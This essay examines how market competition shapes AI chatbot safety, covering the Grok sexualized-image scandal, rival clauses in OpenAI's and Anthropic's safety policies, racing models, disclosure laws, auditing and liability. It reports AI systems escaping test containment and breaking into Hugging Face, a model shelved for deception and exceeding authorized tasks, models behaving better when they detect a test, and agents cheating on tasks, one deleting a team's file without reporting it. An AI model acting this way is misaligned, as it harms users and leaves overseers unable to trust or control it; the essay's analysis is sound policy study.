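The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that about three million were sexualized, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The estimate for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample. The group didn't examine users' requests, so its total may include invented people and pictures that were already sexualized. The New York Times arrived at a lower figure, at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

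Restrictions followed within weeks:

- On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation through Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. People could still make images free of charge in Grok's separate app.
- Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12.
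- On January 14, California's attorney general announced an investigation. X said the same day that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers or anyone else. It also promised to block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.
- The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26.

The restrictions were incomplete. In tests that Reuters published in early February, its reporters uploaded photos of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the people in them had not consented. Grok still produced sexualized images for 45 of the first 55 requests. Anyone could read X's announcement of the change, but only repeated testing could show how well it worked.

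The evidence of motive is less direct at xAI than at Meta. The Washington Post reported in February 2026, citing former employees, that xAI had loosened its controls on sexual material while Musk pushed to make Grok more popular and increase the time people spent on it. As a latecomer competing with ChatGPT, xAI had an obvious reason to want more users and longer use, though a monopolist might want them too. Musk said the issue was free expression and accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

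Grok's downloads rose during the scandal. The Post cited figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than in the same period in December. Downloads don't show how many users stayed, and some may have come out of curiosity or for unrelated features. But people who wanted such images could learn from the news coverage where to get them, and the increase is hard to reconcile with the hope that a scandal will drive users away.

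### What the three cases have in common

| | Meta | Character.AI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users could see | Flirtation | Affection and constant availability | Sexual images and companions |
| What remained hidden | How easily refusals to teenagers gave way | Effects of long use on vulnerable people | How often the safeguards failed |
| Who bore much of the harm | Teenagers and a confused adult | Teenagers and their families | People in the pictures |
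| Evidence of rivalry | Employees' accounts of comparisons with rivals | Founders' reasons for leaving Google | Former employees' accounts of a push for popularity |
| What came before the main restrictions | Press reports, senators' protests and a state lawsuit | Families' lawsuits and regulators' questions | Public outcry, national bans and investigations |

The models of hidden flaws fit Meta's conversations with teenagers best, if we count the parent as the buyer. They fit Grok worst, because its users knew what they were getting, as did the drivers who chose lenient garages in New York. Many of the women in the pictures used X, but leaving the site would not have protected them, because anyone with a photo of them could upload it.

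Companies that were behind also seem to have found permissive rules more appealing. Character.AI was a startup, xAI was a latecomer, and the Journal described Meta's AI as slightly behind the most advanced systems. New garages in New York were likewise the quickest to become lenient when they had rivals nearby. But three scandals can't establish a pattern, because companies that were behind and stayed strict would not have made the news.

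Rivals' stricter rules did little to restrain these companies. When the Journal tested Meta's chatbots, the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini appeared stricter about romantic role-play with characters of high-school age. Meta could have adopted similar rules, but it didn't change its own until reporters contacted it.

Business partners, by contrast, had the motive and the means to object. After the Journal found a Meta chatbot speaking in the voice of an actress from *Frozen*, Disney demanded that Meta stop using its characters in sexual conversations, and Meta limited what its celebrity voices would say. Disney also ordered Character.AI to stop using its characters. Unlike most teenagers or women in strangers' photos, Disney had a valuable name and lawyers to protect it.

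## Why do AI companies' safety policies mention their rivals?

At Meta and xAI, the evidence that rivals influenced safety rules came mostly from employees and court records. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, mention rivals in their published policies on the most severe risks. These policies describe how the companies test a model for dangerous abilities and which safeguards it needs before release. Both companies let some of those requirements depend on what competitors do.

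The policies deal with far larger dangers than a chatbot mishandling one user's crisis. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But users can't see release thresholds any more than they can see testing time. Someone choosing between ChatGPT and Claude can't tell how close either model came to a threshold, or whether either company moved a threshold because of a competitor.

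Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated a safety policy in 2025, although most of the industry's safety measures remain voluntary. They also report that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so even careful testers may miss a danger.

### What the two policies say

The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities in one of these areas and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements there. It must first confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

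- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI announces it publicly.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove this.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Even without a formal change in requirements, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

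In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise this framework. It was still using the framework in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the highest risk level for cybersecurity for the first time.

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original 2023 version as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic would have had to pause if those measures weren't ready. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a list of safeguards it plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and a list of stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone.

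Anthropic had amended the new policy four times by July. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay its own models until it can.
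- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

OpenAI's clause allows it to relax its precautions when a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic has committed to tightening its own if rivals are careful. The first case on Anthropic's list also requires it to be careful when it has no close rival, a situation in which a company kept safe only by competition would be less careful.

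Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite besides competition: tests that couldn't determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security requirements that no company could meet alone. On competition, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. The rewrite also added regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases. Outsiders therefore learn more about Anthropic's safeguards than before, but they have a less definite promise to hold the company to.

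### Is one company's restraint wasted?

Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It wrote that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

For ordinary users, the strength of this argument depends on how many of them leave. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 20 of every million users a year, and two more months of testing would cut this to 10. A careless rival harms 60 per million. If a fifth of the users switch to the rival during the delay and stay there, harm among the original users remains at 20 per million despite the extra testing. If only a tenth switch, it falls to 15. The delay also prevents more harm if the rival is nearly as safe.

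A company can't prevent a catastrophe just by keeping its users, because a careless rival's model can endanger people who never use it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much less one company can achieve alone than a rule that applies to every company. It models the period in which AI progresses from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the share of computing power that each company devotes to making models more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the risk is about 4%. If only one company follows that rule, its rivals also slow down, but by less than the rule would require.

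The starting figures are illustrative, so the comparison matters more than the percentages. Gan also finds that each company races harder when there are more companies. But the model leaves out what companies earn from customers during the race, so it can't show how competition for chatbot users affects safety.

The main objection to clauses about rivals is that they make restraint less likely. If a company knows OpenAI may lower its safety requirements, it has less reason to expect OpenAI to be cautious, and so less reason to be cautious itself. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after OpenAI published it.

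The conditions limit the damage, but they work less well if several companies adopt the same clause. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 10% risk of severe harm, and five other companies then relax their safeguards. Each adds one percentage point and can argue that this isn't a meaningful increase, but together they raise the risk to 15%. The requirement to stay more protective than the careless developer keeps the other companies' safeguards from becoming weaker than that developer's, but still allows them to become almost as weak.

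### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

A threat to relax can also discourage rivals from relaxing first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show when this works. In their model, two companies each choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research.

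If the risk is the same however far ahead of safety research they are, pacing is better for both than racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the yearly rate of disaster while they are ahead, and g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. At full speed, a company's progress makes its own profit grow at rate α and its rival's shrink at rate β. The right side is the yearly profit growth that both companies give up by pacing.

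Suppose α is 30%, β is 20% and g is one half. Profits grow by 10% a year if both companies race and by 5% if both pace, so pacing together is worthwhile if the risk is at least 5% a year. But a company that slows down alone gives up 15% a year, because it also loses ground to its rival. When the risk is between 5% and 15%, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. The objection to rival clauses is strongest in this range.

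In this range, companies can sustain pacing if each holds back as long as its rival appears to and races once it doesn't. This rule is a kind of rival clause. It works only if each company can see what the other is doing, but companies develop models internally for some time before releasing them.

Suppose the risk is 6%, each company makes $1 billion a year, and both discount future profits at 20% a year. Pacing is then worth $6.67 billion to each, counted from the day when faster development would first affect the models on the market. Racing is worth only $6.41 billion if the rival would notice after three months. If the rival would notice only after a year, racing is worth $6.86 billion, because by then the company has built a lasting lead. The companies would therefore stop pacing. The table gives the longest delay at which pacing can continue.

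| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest delay before rivals notice |
|---|---|
| 4% | Pacing fails even without a delay |
| 6% | 8 months |
| 7% | 17 months |
| 10% | 4 years |
| 15% or more | Any delay |

A short delay makes pacing possible, but the companies may still race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies, such as staff from the testing organization METR, so that rivals would learn about internal progress sooner. Anthropic's commitments have the same weakness as the companies' rule in the model, because Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its competitors have strong safeguards. A safety property that users can't see may be almost as hard for a rival to see, so a promise to match it may never take effect.

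The model also suggests that restraint will be hardest to sustain for harms to individual users. A catastrophe would ruin both companies, but failing a suicidal user in a conversation may do little damage to one company and none to its rival. For the companies, this is like a risk well below 5%, at which pacing fails even if each can see everything the other does.

### Companies that held back anyway

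OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026 without waiting for its rivals. Its models had escaped containment during tests of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

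In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

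Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model, after which it could no longer control how people used it.

These cases are evidence against the idea that competition always forces companies to cut safety that users cannot see. OpenAI gave up time, which rivals could use to win customers, and Moonshot gave up points on a test that buyers can compare. Both sacrifices were limited, since OpenAI had a replacement ready within about two months and Kimi's score was still far above its predecessor's 33%.

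The dangers could also hurt the companies themselves. A business that lets an AI agent work on its computers will notice if the agent exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have lost valuable customers by releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Unlike many failures in private conversations, the break-in at Hugging Face also had an identifiable victim and culprit, which the reputation models require.

### Can rivals agree to be careful?

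If restraint puts a company at a disadvantage only because its rivals might not follow, the companies could agree to hold back together. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes such a proposal. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of agreed capability limits. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit would be or how a company could show it was ready to pass it.

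An agreement that covers only safeguards may not stop companies from racing. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Audits could still make each AI system safer, but in Gan's model the companies gain as much from speeding up as they did before the accord.

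A limit on speed, however, looks more like the kind of agreement competition law exists to prevent. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question in November, most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

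Subscribers would notice if better models came out more slowly, but not the extra safety they might get in return. Companies allowed to discuss safety with each other could also use those talks to protect their profits, as Kranton's professional associations could. The narrow waiver Anthropic requested wouldn't remove that danger, because the pace of development affects both safety and what customers get for their money.

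Safeguards for individual users may require a less restrictive agreement than one to slow down AI development. Chatbot companies could agree on a minimum test of how their products handle long conversations with users in crisis, and still compete on price, speed, release dates and how far they exceeded the minimum. Such an agreement would be easier to defend in court than one to slow down, and easier for outsiders to check.

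## Which disclosure rules make hidden safety count?

Chatbot companies could agree on a minimum crisis test, or a law could require one, but the results would affect competition only if buyers learned them and acted on them. In the economic models, a rule that makes companies disclose such results must meet several conditions to work.

In Armstrong and Chen's model, sellers cheat people who compare only prices, so the information has to reach buyers who weren't looking for it. A long report that only careful users read changes little. Companies may not want to expose a flaw they share, as in the hotel example, so a government or a testing body has to issue the warning, or the law has to require it. Users also need scores that are on a common scale and hard for a careless company to fake.

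Disclosure could work even if few people read it before signing up. In the reputation models, a company has more reason to keep its safeguards if users would soon notice them missing, and newspaper coverage of a yearly test could help users notice sooner.

Information won't help where users already know what they are getting, as with tools for making intimate images of other people.

### Why companies keep quiet about bad results

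If users treated silence as bad news, companies would publish their results without a law requiring it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in the laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a number from one to five and could show it to a second player, the receiver, or stay silent. The sender couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one.

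If receivers were fully skeptical, they would guess one, the lowest number, whenever a sender stayed silent, and every sender with a higher number would then show it. In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, so their silence was not a mistake. If receivers guess two when they see nothing, a sender with a one gains by hiding it, and a sender with a two loses nothing.

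These conditions favored disclosure, because showing the number cost nothing and the receivers knew that the sender had a number and what it could be. A chatbot user may not know that companies test their products on crisis conversations, and so won't notice when one hasn't published its results. The user also rarely gets the feedback that made receivers more skeptical.

### Choosing among ten AI systems

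Erlei and colleagues tested what people do when a quality score appears next to each product. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions: ten about whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten about loan applications and ten about whether a hotel review was fake. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

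Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. All the good systems had a high accuracy score, but so did a third of the bad ones, just as a chatbot can do well on a standard test and fail in real use. A second score, for training data quality, identified every bad system. Some participants saw no scores and others saw only the accuracy score. The first two percentages in the table follow from this design, and the last column shows what the accuracy score was worth to participants.

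| Bad systems out of ten | Correct answers from a system picked at random | Correct answers from one with a high accuracy score | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when people saw the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to get about 55% of these questions right on their own. With six bad systems, the accuracy score therefore made AI worth using when it otherwise would not have been. With nine, even a system with a high score was bad three times out of four. Participants would have done better to use none of them, but they still handed over about a third of their decisions.

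The score helped people choose better systems but did not change how often they used AI. Another 30 participants saw both scores in a market with nine bad systems and could always identify the good one. They got about three more answers right per ten decisions than people without scores. But they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions to AI, and earned on average 147 coins less than the 810 they could have expected by handing over all of them. That loss implies they were right only about half the time when they decided for themselves. Overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI could all explain why they didn't hand over more decisions.

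Disclosure may therefore be better at steering people from one product to another than at changing how much they use AI. For crisis safeguards, a rule mostly needs to steer people between products. But the experiment made this easy because the scores were accurate, the systems did not differ in speed or warmth, and no company could tune its product to the score.

Participants without scores learned little from experience, although they found out after every decision whether it was correct. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. This doesn't refute the reputation models, because each round used a new set of ten systems, so nobody could learn to avoid a particular one.

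### Grades in restaurant windows and labels in app stores

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. A public inspector assigned the A, B or C, and customers saw it before they sat down. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. They estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%, and not only because diners moved to cleaner restaurants.

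The evidence for a health benefit weakened when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the southern part of the state shortly before the county introduced the cards, so illness was likely to fall afterward anyway. It fell similarly in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The cards may still have improved kitchens, but higher scores are weaker evidence of that than they seem, because inspectors may be tempted to add a point when it would turn a B into an A.

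App stores tried something that looks similar. Apple has required privacy labels since December 2020, and Google followed with its own, but developers fill in the labels themselves. A Washington Post columnist who spot-checked Apple's labels within weeks of launch found that many were false. In 2023, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compared Google's labels for 40 popular apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them.

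A privacy label is also harder to use than a grade, because it lists types of data and what the app does with them, and users have to decide whether one app's list is worse than another's. A safety label that a chatbot company wrote for its own product would probably have both weaknesses. A grade from an outside tester, shown where people download or open the chatbot, would be closer to the card in the window.

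### What four state laws require

Three American states have passed laws that require AI companies to disclose some safety information. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to large developers of the most advanced models, and California's SB 243 applies to companion chatbots.

| Law | What companies disclose | To whom | How anyone checks it | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
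| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, risk assessments of new models, and serious incidents within 15 days | The public; incidents go to the state | No compulsory audit, but penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers | Catastrophic |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework, and critical incidents within 72 hours | The public; incidents go to the state | State enforcement, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Catastrophic |
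| SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same as in the other two states | The public and the state | An independent audit every year from 2028 | Catastrophic |
| SB 243, in force since January 2026 | That the chatbot is an AI, how the company responds to talk of suicide and, from July 2027, a yearly count of crisis referrals | Users and the public; the count goes to the state's suicide prevention office | No compulsory audit, but injured users can sue | Suicide, self-harm and sexual content for minors |

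The New York details are from *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) by the news site The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that failed a thousand suicidal users in separate conversations would hardly fit that definition. Illinois will have auditors, but they won't examine crisis safeguards. The California law that covers those safeguards provides for no auditors.

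Few consumers will read a safety framework, and each company writes its own, with its own thresholds. Regulators, journalists and rival developers are likelier to read the frameworks and could still find them useful, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model companies can hold back only if each can see what the others are doing. How much anyone learns will depend partly on the details that states settle after passing a law. Ziosi (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to influence AI rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

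SB 243 comes closer to what users need. It defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship, which could plausibly include general chatbots such as ChatGPT. It requires a notice that the chatbot is an AI where a reasonable person might take it for a human. A clear notice might have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, who asked Meta's character several times whether it was real. But users who know that a chatbot is an AI still don't know how it behaves hours into a crisis.

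A company can report more crisis referrals than a competitor even if its chatbot misses a larger share of the people who need one. Suppose 10,000 users of one chatbot talk about suicide in a year and it refers 9,000 of them to a crisis service. Another chatbot has 40,000 such users and refers 12,000. The second company reports the higher number, although its chatbot missed 70% of the people who needed a referral, compared with 10% at the first. The share of warranted referrals that a chatbot makes would be a useful figure. The Youth AI Safety Institute measured this and found that ChatGPT's teen mode missed more than one in four. A state could require the same test of every company and publish the results side by side.

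### A public ranking of AI models

Outside testers can publish comparable scores without waiting for a law. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 safety tests, on December 1, 2026. In one test, AI agents do ordinary computer tasks in 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan counts how often they cheat by taking a shortcut that looks like success. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space but deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

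| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is much too large to be due to chance.

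OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the seven lowest cheating rates, but a company's name isn't always a reliable guide to how often a model cheats. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. A person who opens Gemini may not know which model is answering, and a worse model can benefit from a better one's reputation.

The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in material an agent reads, according to Faisal. Gray Swan has separate tests for sycophancy and for dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users. A single combined grade would be easier to read, but someone would have to decide how much cheating on a computer task matters compared with flattering a lonely user.

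The tracker is only days old, and nobody has shown that its scores change which chatbot people use. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' study used scores shown on the same screen as the choice, whereas the tracker is on Gray Swan's website. Businesses are more likely than consumers to look it up, because an agent that deletes another team's files costs them money. In the earlier example with three equal companies, a better safeguard paid for itself only if it attracted at least a sixth of the rivals' users, and one large business customer can move thousands of users at once. But businesses have less reason to ask about sycophancy or suicide.

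### When companies prepare for the test

A published score gives companies a reason to improve whatever the test measures. Suppose a company has four teams working on crisis safeguards, two on the chatbot's first reply to a worrying message and two on long conversations. A new public test scores only first replies, which makes work on them three times as profitable. Under the assumptions of the ten-team example, one team moves to first replies, leaving one on long conversations. The score rises, but the safeguards for long conversations, which the Raine family says failed, get worse. Dranove and Satterthwaite's warning about better price information also applies to safety scores.

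Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models to memorize the answers. Developers can still train on similar scenarios, and the improvement may carry over to real use or may appear only in situations that resemble the test.

Models can also make test results misleading. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. A model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have a skill it lacks. A model can also appear safer than it is if it recognizes a safety test and behaves better than usual.

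Testers can reduce both problems by using ordinary accounts, varying the questions and letting conversations run for hours. An account's history also matters. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's trial, parents got alerts only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Testers would have concluded that the alerts never worked if they had used only new accounts, and would have missed the failure if they had used only old ones.

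### Who should pay the auditor?

New York drivers choose their own emissions inspectors, who therefore have a reason to please them. Similarly, factories in Gujarat, India, each chose and paid the auditor who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants there. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit even where the true level was higher.

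For a random half of the plants that required audits, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements as a check, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

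If AI developers choose and pay their own auditors under the Illinois law, they could recreate Gujarat's problem. The state could avoid this by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the auditors itself. Repeat measurements should also be cheaper for a chatbot than for a factory chimney, since a second tester can rerun many of the same conversations if the company keeps the old version available.

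AI testing organizations have begun to write rules about independence. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to have a conflict-of-interest policy. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce publishes one. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy and received no money from AI developers themselves in 2025. But donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue that year, and donations from OpenAI employees made up 6%. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to developers.

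Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, considers AEF-1 far too weak. The standard's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also can't deal with a subtler pressure on evaluators, who may be denied access to a company's next model if they publish a harsh report. Gujarat's auditors similarly worried about losing clients. Random assignment would remove this pressure only if the law also gave assigned auditors a right to the access their work requires. Tests of publicly available products avoid this problem because anyone with an account can run them, but they can't check what a company did before release.

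### Letting rivals test each other

Competitors have the skill to test each other's products and a motive to find faults. In 2002, Dutch authorities stopped sales of Sony's PlayStation because a cable contained the toxic metal cadmium, reputedly after a tip from one of Sony's competitors. Sony lost $110 million in revenue. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) opens with this case and models how such enforcement works.

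A regulator may have to spend up to $200,000 to check one computer for six restricted substances. A rival already has the equipment, knows which parts tend to fail and can tell the regulator where to look, so the regulator only has to confirm the fault. The rival gains when the regulator blocks the product. This avoids the curse of debiasing, since the rival doesn't have to teach customers anything.

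In the model, a little testing by the regulator doesn't change the chance of catching a violation, because companies cut their own testing by just enough to offset it. If the regulator tests a lot, companies stop testing altogether and may even comply less. As competitors are added, the chance of detection rises at first and then falls, because in a market with many companies, each gains little from removing one competitor.

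Rival testing works best with a moderate number of strong brands and a standard that customers value. The leading chatbots would fit these conditions fairly well if the standard concerned crises. A company could test a competitor's chatbot for the price of a subscription. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried a cooperative version, publishing in August 2025 the results of tests they had agreed to run on each other's models.

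The approach has gaps. In the model, companies don't test weak competitors that take few of their customers, so those competitors don't comply, and more of them enter the market. A small companion app with poor safeguards could therefore escape notice even if its users were unusually vulnerable. A regulator could spend its own testing budget on these apps, where it would not displace tests by rivals. The model also leaves out the risk of a truce, in which two companies that know their chatbots have the same weakness choose not to report each other. The approach can't start until a law sets a testable standard for how chatbots handle crisis conversations.

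### Fines for false safety claims

Janssen and Roy (2019), in *Regulating Product Communication*, find that fining companies that lie about safety can backfire, even though it seems an obvious way to make their claims believable. In their model, each of two sellers has either a good or a bad product, and buyers can't tell which. A seller can pay to advertise that its product is good, even if it is bad.

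Without fines, nobody believes the advertisements, so sellers don't run any. Buyers judge quality by price instead. A high price is convincing only if a seller with a bad product earns enough at a low price that it has no reason to charge the high price too. To earn that much, the seller with the bad product has to sell to some buyers even when the other seller has a good product that would be worth the extra cost.

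A small fine for false claims makes claims of quality somewhat more believable. Sellers of good products then pay to advertise because it helps them compete, but some buyers still end up with bad products. The advertising costs society more than it gains, so low fines are always worse than none. High fines solve the problem if honest claims are cheap to make. If honest claims are expensive, no fine is high enough, and in the model it is best to have none.

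This result depends on buyers being able to learn something from prices. Free chatbots have no price to learn from, so a small fine would not replace a working signal. The point about cost applies better here. A single company would find it expensive to convince the public that its chatbot is safe in a crisis, but if a public body gave every chatbot the same test, an honest company would only have to quote its score.

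The size of the fine also matters. New York's law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company can also avoid fines for false claims by making no claims. Consumer protection suits, such as New Mexico's against Meta, have the same limit when they depend on what a company told the public. Fines for false claims therefore need to accompany a duty to publish the results, or cautious companies will say less about safety.

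## Which liability rules make hidden safety pay?

Liability makes a company pay for some of the harm its product does, so a safeguard can save the company money even if no user notices it. A company can avoid fines for false safety claims by making none, but people injured by its product can still sue, regardless of what the company said or what users knew when they signed up.

### Why liability works without informed users

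Suppose dropping a safeguard saves a company $1 per user and adds $4 of expected harm. Users who could see this would pay $4 less for the product, so the company would lose $3 per user. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, begin with this case, where buyers can see how careful a firm is. The firm then takes proper care without any liability, whether it is a monopolist or has many rivals, and lawsuits would only add legal costs.

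Users who can't see the safeguard don't pay less when it disappears. Without liability, the company then takes as little care as it can, and rational users expect this. Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm caused by a defective product whether or not the maker was careless, makes the company pay the $4 instead. According to Daughety and Reinganum, the economist Michael Spence showed in 1977 that firms in a competitive market without liability take the wrong amount of care whether buyers overestimate or underestimate safety, and that strict liability corrects this too.

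*Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising* (Scheffman and Appelbaum, 1980) extends Spence's model. In the extended model, if buyers have no direct information about reliability, a firm makes its product more reliable only while each improvement costs less than it saves in payments for failures. The size of those payments therefore determines how reliable the product is.

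Some safeguards also reduce use, for example by ending a long conversation. Suppose dropping one saves $1 per user, brings in $2 from extra use and adds $4 of expected harm. If φ is the share of the harm the company expects to pay for, it keeps the safeguard when

4φ > 1 + 2, which gives φ > 75%

Competition raises this threshold if the extra use comes from rivals. Suppose $1.50 of the $2 is business taken from them. A company with no rivals would then gain only $1.50 by dropping the safeguard, and having to pay for 38% of the harm would be enough to stop it.

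### How companies end up paying less

Suppose the $4 comes from one user in 250,000 losing $1 million. A company with 10 million users then causes 40 such losses, or $40 million of harm. The table shows how easily the company's expected payment per user falls below the $3 it gains from each.

| What happens after the harm | Expected payment per user | Does the company keep the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
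| All victims recover their full loss | $4.00 | Yes |
| Half of them can't prove what caused it | $2.00 | No |
| The law caps damages at $500,000 per victim | $2.00 | No |
| The company has spent its gains and has $20 million left | $2.00 | No |
| 90% sue, 90% of those win, and courts award 90% of the loss | $2.92 | No |

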